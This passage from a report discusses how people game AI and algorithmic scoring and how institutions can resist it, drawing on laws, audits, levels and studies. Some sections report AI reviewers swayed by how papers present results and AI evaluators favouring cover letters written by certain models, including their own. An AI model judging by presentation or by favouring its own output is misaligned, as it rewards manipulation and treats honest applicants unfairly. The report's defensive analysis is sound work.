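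The Platform Work Directive requires the most disclosure about scoring. It covers people who work through apps, including self-employed drivers and couriers. Platforms must tell them the main factors their automated systems use, how important each is and how workers' behaviour affects decisions. Workers can ask for an explanation of a decision and for human review, and the platform must answer a review request within two weeks. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account.

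These rules would help the freelancer who asked how anyone was supposed to improve. They would also show couriers which figures are most worth faking. If platforms shared their records from before and after the change, researchers could measure how much gaming the disclosure caused.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive*. DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026) reported that the German government was still drafting its law in May. Workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has written it into national law.

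#### New York City

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers to notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using an automated tool to screen them, and to say which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Applicants can also ask in writing what type of data the tool uses and where the data come from, if this isn't on the employer's website. The law doesn't entitle them to the weights, their own score or the reasons for a rejection.

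Employers must also publish a summary of a yearly bias audit, in which an independent auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. In the city's worked example, a tool selects 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants. Readers can spot possible discrimination from figures like these without learning how to raise their own scores. But the required calculations don't test whether the tool picks good employees, and the law doesn't require employers to act on the results, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Employers must still follow separate discrimination laws.

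The law also leaves out many uses of AI. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law might therefore not cover an employer that gives an AI score and an interview equal weight.

The city has enforced the law since July 2023. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. In November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale told companies in *Don’t Try This in New York City* to expect tougher enforcement from the department responsible, which has a new commissioner and more money and staff. Its advice included listing any automated hiring tools they use.

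## Ways to make AI feedback harder to game

Whatever an institution reveals about a score, it still has to decide what to measure, how much should depend on the score, and how to check that people earned it. The table compares the main options. Researchers have tested few of these options on people with much at stake.

| Design choice | How it could help | Main cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
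| Score causes of the goal | Honest effort raises the score | Someone has to find out what the causes are | Simulated responses to real data |
| Levels that people can lose | Lasting skill pays off repeatedly | The design fails if its estimates are wrong | Theory and simulation |
| Lower stakes | People have less reason to fake | People also have less reason to improve | Workplace and school records |
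| A separate, unrewarded measure | It shows whether the goal has advanced | A second system to run | Comparisons of school tests |
| Random audits | Faking stops paying | False accusations | Theory and simulation |
| Regular revision | It closes known loopholes | Honest people have to adjust too | Small experiments and exam records |
| Human review and appeals | People can correct the software's mistakes | Time and money | Exam records |

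### Scoring what causes the goal

The most direct way to discourage gaming is to score the outcome itself, but outcomes often come too late or depend on luck. A lender can't wait to see who repays before deciding who gets a loan, and a careful driver may be hit by a careless one. The next best choice is to score behaviour that causes the outcome.

Chen, Wang and Liu (2020), in *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, show how to train a classifier to do this. They sort the data about a person into things nobody can change, such as age, things that people can change to improve the true outcome, such as education, and things that people can change without improving it, such as their social media presence. If nobody knows what effect a change would have, they treat it as gaming. They then train the classifier to keep this sum as small as possible:

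error rate if everyone games + λ × share of people refused after honest effort

λ is the weight the designer puts on giving people an honest way to succeed. The classifier is designed only to resist gaming when λ is zero, and it accepts everyone when λ is very large.

Chen and colleagues compared this method with three others on real data, but simulated how people would respond. The table shows results for predicting credit defaults and high incomes. "Honest route" is the share of unqualified people who could get accepted by making only honest changes.

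| | Ordinary classifier | Fakeable data left out | Strategy-robust classifier | Trained for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: error if everyone games | 35% | 30% | 37% | 29% |
| Credit: honest route | 44% | 41% | 35% | 56% |
| Income: error if everyone games | 49% | 34% | 29% | 29% |
| Income: honest route | 26% | 62% | 32% | 52% |

Training for improvement did well on both, but Chen and colleagues overstate the result when they write that it gave the most improvement on every dataset. On the income data, leaving out whatever people could fake gave more of them an honest way to improve. That approach also made more errors, 34% compared with 23% for the ordinary classifier before anyone gamed. On a fourth dataset, of spam email, leaving out fakeable data led to fewer errors under gaming than training for improvement did. A company should therefore try this simpler option first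 and see how much accuracy it loses.

The number of people who could succeed through honest effort isn't the number who would improve, because some may fake instead when faking is easier. Chen and colleagues prove that if their classifier gives any weight to a feature people can fake, almost everyone who responds to it will fake at least a little.

The method also depends on knowing which changes are real improvements. In a test on artificial data, when Chen and colleagues deliberately mislabelled one fakeable feature as a real cause, the error rate under gaming rose from 21% to 25%.

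### Levels that people can lose

People often have to game each new assessment from scratch, while a skill they have learned carries over. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) uses this difference to design a series of levels with rising standards and rewards. A person who meets the next level's standard moves up, and one who falls below the current level's standard moves down.

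Suppose a language learner can pass a test by studying for 10 hours or by spending 5 hours on a way to cheat. If there is only one test, cheating is easier. But if the tests continue and the learner retains 80% of what they study, 10 hours of study now saves 8 hours next time. If the learner values an hour saved later at 80% of an hour saved now, that saving is equivalent to 6.4 hours today. Studying then takes a net 3.6 hours, less than the 5 hours needed to cheat.

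Huang and colleagues prove that no set of levels can make people study if cheating takes less effort than this reduced figure. At 3 hours, the learner would always cheat. At 5 hours, the learner can be motivated to study if the rewards are large enough and the levels are well spaced. If the steps between levels are too big, people cheat or give up. Steps can also be too small, because reaching a higher level may itself help people improve, for example by bringing better teaching, and someone who cheats their way up can then rely on that help instead of studying.

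The design can fail if the designer overestimates how much of their improvement people retain. Huang and colleagues simulated a lender with several levels of credit, using real credit scores only as people's starting points. When the designer overestimated retention by 10%, everyone ended up gaming. Underestimating it by the same amount did almost no harm. A designer who isn't sure should therefore assume that people forget quickly and find improvement hard.

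Levels also make sense only when the score measures something that lasts. Uber Pro had status levels, but accepting 85% of trip requests this month doesn't make it easier to accept 85% next month.

### Lowering the stakes

People have less reason to game a score when less depends on it. In *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, Neal (2013) describes research on schools where officials judge teachers by a test. Scores on that test typically rise, but scores on low-stakes tests of the same subject often rise much more slowly or not at all. Neal cautions that this doesn't prove the scores are inflated, because no two tests cover exactly the same material. Pointless queries also fell substantially at the Chinese company that halved its quota for AI use.

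Lowering the stakes weakens the incentive to improve as well as the incentive to game. In the step-app model, halving the reward halves the real steps along with the fake ones. Lower stakes are therefore most useful where gaming itself does harm, such as by displacing exercise that the app can't record.

Gradual rewards can also reduce the temptation to cheat just below a cut-off. If the insurer pays $1 for reaching 10,000 steps, a customer on 9,800 can earn the whole dollar by shaking the phone for another 200. If it pays 10 cents per thousand steps instead, those 200 steps earn 2 cents. But a customer on 4,000 steps, who might not have bothered to fake another 6,000, now earns something for every fake step. A gradual reward therefore replaces a strong temptation for a few people with a weak one for everybody. This is probably an improvement when faking takes some effort, but that conclusion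 comes from reasoning about incentives, not from experiments.

#### Keeping coaching apart from pay

People who want to improve need to know what they did badly, but they have a reason to hide their mistakes if the same record affects their pay. Neal argues that the features that make tests easy to coach for do no harm when teachers use the scores only to find out what their students know. By the same reasoning, a company could give its staff an AI coach and keep the coach's records out of decisions about pay, promotion and ranking.

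Some evidence is consistent with this. Uber drivers drove better after learning how they had been driving, and borrowers paid slightly more bills on time after emails encouraged them to look at their credit scores. But neither trial compared private feedback with the same feedback tied to pay, so neither shows that separating feedback from pay helps.

If a company keeps AI coaching records out of performance reviews, it gives up useful information, and its staff may not believe its promise to do so. Some Amazon employees padded their AI use even though the company had told them it wouldn't count in their reviews. The promise is more credible if managers can't open the records at all, for instance because the AI coach stores them only on the employee's phone.

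### A measure that nobody is paid to raise

If staff tailor their work to what an AI scores highly, their scores will rise whether or not the work improves. A second measure can reveal this, as long as nobody gains from raising it.

Neal explains why one test can't easily do both jobs. To compare this year's pupils with last year's, a test needs some questions whose difficulty its developers already know, so many modern tests take a fifth or more of their questions from the previous year's paper. Strict rules for writing new questions also make the format predictable. Teachers can get old papers and drill pupils on them.

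Neal proposes two separate tests. One would repeat some questions to track learning over time, with no consequences for teachers. The other would judge teachers and would use new questions in changing formats. It couldn't show whether pupils knew more than last year's pupils, but it could rank them against pupils elsewhere who had started at a similar level. Teachers whose pupils ranked higher would get better ratings. Each pupil's rank would be less precise, but some of the errors would cancel out across a class or school.

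This was an untested proposal for further research. Schools would have to run two tests, and pupils might not try hard on one that didn't count. Ranking could also discourage teachers from sharing good ideas, since another school's gains would hurt their own standing.

The same approach could work outside schools. A call centre might use an AI to rate how its staff handle calls, then survey a random sample of customers by phone a month later to ask whether their problem was solved. If the AI's ratings rose for a year and the share of solved problems didn't, staff would probably have learned to game the ratings. The survey shouldn't record which employee took each call, or managers may start to judge staff by it too.

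### Random audits

An independent measure can show that scores are inflated, but not who inflated them. Audits can, and they may also make gaming unprofitable.

Suppose a delivery rider gains $20 by faking a location but loses $60 if the platform finds out. If the platform catches one case in four, the rider breaks even on average, gaining $60 from three cases and losing $60 on the fourth. If the platform catches more than a quarter of cases, faking loses money.

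Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add audits to the usual model of gaming. In one of their examples, scaled here to dollars, a loan is worth $100 to an applicant, and a lender who catches a lie can impose a loss of $100. The applicant can qualify by earning a credential, which takes $60 worth of effort, or by exaggerating their savings, which takes $20. Being caught would leave the applicant $200 worse off than getting the loan, so a 5% chance of being caught raises the expected cost of lying from $20 to $30, still less than the $60 for the credential. The credential becomes the better option when the chance of being caught exceeds 20%. At 40%, for example, the expected cost of lying is $100.

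Audits let the lender keep using information about savings, which may be a good guide to who will repay. Without them, the lender would have to give savings less weight or ignore them, which would hurt honest savers.

#### The cost of false alarms

Checks also flag honest people. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 riders are gaming the system, and a check catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the honest riders. Checking all 1,000 would flag 45 riders who are gaming the system and about 48 who are not, so more than half of those flagged would be honest.

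| | Riders checked | Gamers flagged | Honest riders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 riders gaming, platform checks everyone | 1,000 | 45 | about 48 |
| 10 riders gaming, platform checks everyone | 1,000 | 9 | about 50 |
| Nobody gaming, platform checks 28% at random | 280 | 0 | 14 |

As fewer people game, a larger share of the flags are mistakes. But the platform doesn't need to check everyone. If it checks 28% of riders at random and the check catches 90% of gamers, a gamer has a 25.2% chance of being caught. That chance is just high enough to make faking unprofitable, and the platform flags far fewer honest people than if it checked everyone. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti likewise conclude that the best amount of checking is the least that deters gaming.

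The platform could save money by punishing more and checking less. If a flagged rider lost $140 instead of $60, it would need to catch only one case in eight, so it could check 14% of riders. That would wrongly flag 7 honest riders instead of 14, but their total losses would rise from $840 to $980. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will choose the harshest penalty allowed and check as little as it can. A decision-maker who took the harm to honest riders into account would check more and punish less.

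A flag should therefore lead to a second check before any penalty. If the second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would clear all but two or three of the 48 honest riders and still confirm about 40 of the 45 gamers. But real checks often make the same mistakes. A rider whose phone has a faulty GPS chip would probably fail any check based on location, so the second check should use different evidence.

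*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) shows that the best audit policy is simple when everyone above a fixed standard gets the reward, but that a good policy is much harder to find when only the top few people do. This difficulty is a drawback of schemes that rank people against each other, including Neal's.

Audits deter only people who expect them, so an institution should announce how often it checks but not whom it will check next. Even then, audits can detect only false information, so they will miss neglect and surrogation.

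### Revising the score

Once an institution knows how people game a score, it can change the rule or retrain its software. Training an activity classifier on known tricks made it much better at recognising people who were pretending to walk. But people who want a high score will look for new tricks, as the American exam for accountants shows.

Neal reports that the pass rate on the exam's regulation section rose from just over 40% in 2005 to over 50% in 2010, while the content and format stayed roughly the same. In 2011 the examiners changed the format but not the content, and the pass rate fell by more than a tenth before partly recovering in 2012. The examiners' scoring method was supposed to keep the standard constant, and accounting courses are unlikely to have improved and then got worse so quickly. Neal argues that exam preparation companies had worked out the old format and then began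 to work out the new one.

Each revision therefore protects only temporarily, and it makes honest people learn the new format too. Revising can also make things worse, as repeated retraining eventually did in Björkegren and colleagues' simulations of credit scoring. One way to slow this cycle of gaming and revision is to use a strategy-robust rule from the start.

Revising targets carries a different risk. If a warehouse raises its quota whenever workers beat it, they will learn not to beat it. A company can avoid this by promising to keep a target fixed for a set period, but then it can't correct a bad target until the period ends.

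### Who should judge

Using several criteria can make gaming harder, as with the teacher who counts both homework and a test. Almog and colleagues had this in mind when they chose three criteria for grading captions. They didn't compare the three criteria with a single one, so their experiment can't show whether using three made gaming harder.

When they asked ChatGPT to apply all three criteria at once, it sometimes gave the same mark and the same justification for each, so using three criteria added little to using one. They solved this problem by asking about each criterion separately.

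Human review can catch mistakes that software misses, but it is expensive. Grading all the captions with ChatGPT cost $11.67, while paying three graduate students cost $6,480, for an average of 54 hours each. Paying one student to regrade only a random 5% would have cost about $108.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), five admissions officers judged whether essays were written by a person or an AI. Most could tell the difference to some extent, but one gave nearly every essay the same rating. A reviewer who only glances at an AI's verdict may add little protection against gaming.

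The person who got a score often knows best what the software missed, and an appeal lets them point it out. Karjus and colleagues report that 51% of the 69 appeals in Estonia's 2023 national essay exam led to a higher mark, and that the rate was higher the next year. Only about 1% of students appealed, and they presumably had better grounds than most, so these figures don't mean that half of all marks were too low. Nobody appeals against a score that is too high, so an institution that wants to find gaming also needs audits.

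### Do language models make gaming harder?

Language models can grade work that was once too expensive to grade at scale. Karjus and colleagues spent around $20 to have one model mark 781 essays on nine criteria. At that price, an exam board could replace some predictable multiple-choice questions with new, open-ended ones, which are harder to drill for. Neal's high-stakes test would also be cheaper to run.

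Language models may also be harder to fool with superficial tricks. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told two AI models to rewrite 120 research papers in different styles without changing the scientific content. Five AI reviewers then scored every version. Fancier vocabulary and sentences made almost no difference to the scores on average, although older essay graders tend to reward long and rare words.

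The reviewers' scores depended partly on how the papers presented their evidence. Versions that emphasised the results scored 0.29 points higher than the originals on average, and versions that played them down scored 0.30 points lower. Switching between these two versions changed a paper's chance of getting at least a weak accept recommendation by an average of 13 percentage points. Telling the reviewers to be strict lowered scores by 1.36 points but did not consistently make them less sensitive to presentation.

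Some of the difference may be justified, since a paper that explains its evidence clearly is more useful. The rewriting models may also have changed the meaning in places, because the automatic checks covered only things like citations and equations. But a difference this large would give authors a reason to polish the presentation instead of running another experiment.

#### The applicant's choice of AI

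Job applicants may gain or lose depending on which AI helps them write. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) gives evidence that models favour résumés they wrote themselves over equivalent ones written by people. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate in that research at 67% to 82%.

Pagan and colleagues then tested what happens when every applicant uses AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters to accompany 50 real CVs for each of ten jobs, and nine of the models scored the letters out of 10. When the evaluators saw only the letters, those by the most favoured model scored 0.45 points above average and those by the least favoured 0.53 below. By comparison, the evaluators rated the CVs of strong candidates 2.25 points higher than those of moderate ones.

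Small models that run free on a laptop did worst, so the bias may penalise applicants who don't pay for AI. In the worst pairing, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letter. An applicant who learned which model an employer used could exploit the bias without becoming better at the job.

Showing the evaluators the CV as well cut the most favoured model's advantage from 0.45 points to 0.12. This supports using several sources of evidence, especially ones that are harder to invent than a letter. But one evaluator became much more sensitive to which model had written the letter when it also saw the CV, so an employer should test the exact system and documents it plans to use.

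AI can also weaken the evidence before anyone evaluates it. Pagan and colleagues cite a study of Freelancer.com which found that written applications stopped being a useful sign of ability once AI made them easy to produce, and that highly able workers were hired 19% less often as a result. Using a better AI judge can't fix this, because the applications no longer contain the information it would need.

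Language models are therefore most likely to reduce gaming when they grade fresh work that people do under supervision, and least likely to when they judge polished text that another AI could have written. Neither set of experiments on AI judges had human participants trying to win anything, so the results show that the weak points exist but not how many people would exploit them.

### An AI coach for delivery riders

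Suppose a food-delivery platform wants fewer crashes and plans to give its riders an AI coach. The coach would use sensors in the riders' phones to detect hard braking and sharp turns, then suggest safer habits after each shift. The platform could make the following choices.

| Choice | What the platform does | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| What to score | Scores how riders brake and turn, not how fast they deliver | Evidence from Uber drivers, and an argument that it applies to bikes |
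| Stakes | Shows the coaching score only to the rider and keeps it out of pay and shifts | Mostly argument |
| Separate measure | Counts crashes and rewards nobody for a low number | Argument, based on Neal's two tests |
| Audits | Checks a random sample of deliveries for faked locations | Theory |
| Revision | Retrains the sensor software on known tricks | A small experiment with phones |
| Judge | Has a person decide on any penalty and hear appeals | Exam records, and argument |

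Keeping the coaching score private matters most for safety, because riders may brake too late if they could lose shifts for a hard stop. Private scores remove that pressure and most of the reason to cheat, so the platform wouldn't need to audit them. It should save its audits for things that affect pay, such as a rider's location.

Pay could depend on deliveries that customers confirm with a code. Such codes seem to have worked for one platform. But paying for each delivery also rewards speed, which could work against the coach's advice. The platform could reduce this risk by paying for waiting time and setting deadlines that a careful rider can meet. Both suggestions rest on reasoning alone, and paying for waiting time would give some riders a reason to wait longer.

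The platform should probably not give riders levels to climb, because it doesn't know how long safer habits last. Huang and colleagues' simulations show that levels can fail badly when a designer overestimates this.

A language model could turn the sensor data into plain advice and let riders explain an unusual reading, such as a road full of potholes. If a rider is accused of faking a location, a person, not the model, should check the restaurant's records and decide whether to believe the rider, because AI reviewers can respond to how people present their evidence as well as to the evidence.

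None of this shows that the coach would prevent crashes. To find out, the platform could give it to half of its riders, chosen at random, and compare the two groups' crash rates. If 4% of riders normally crash in a year and the coach cut this to 3%, the platform would need about 5,300 riders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller platform could pool its results with others or run the trial for longer, rather than settle for the coaching score because it is quicker to measure.
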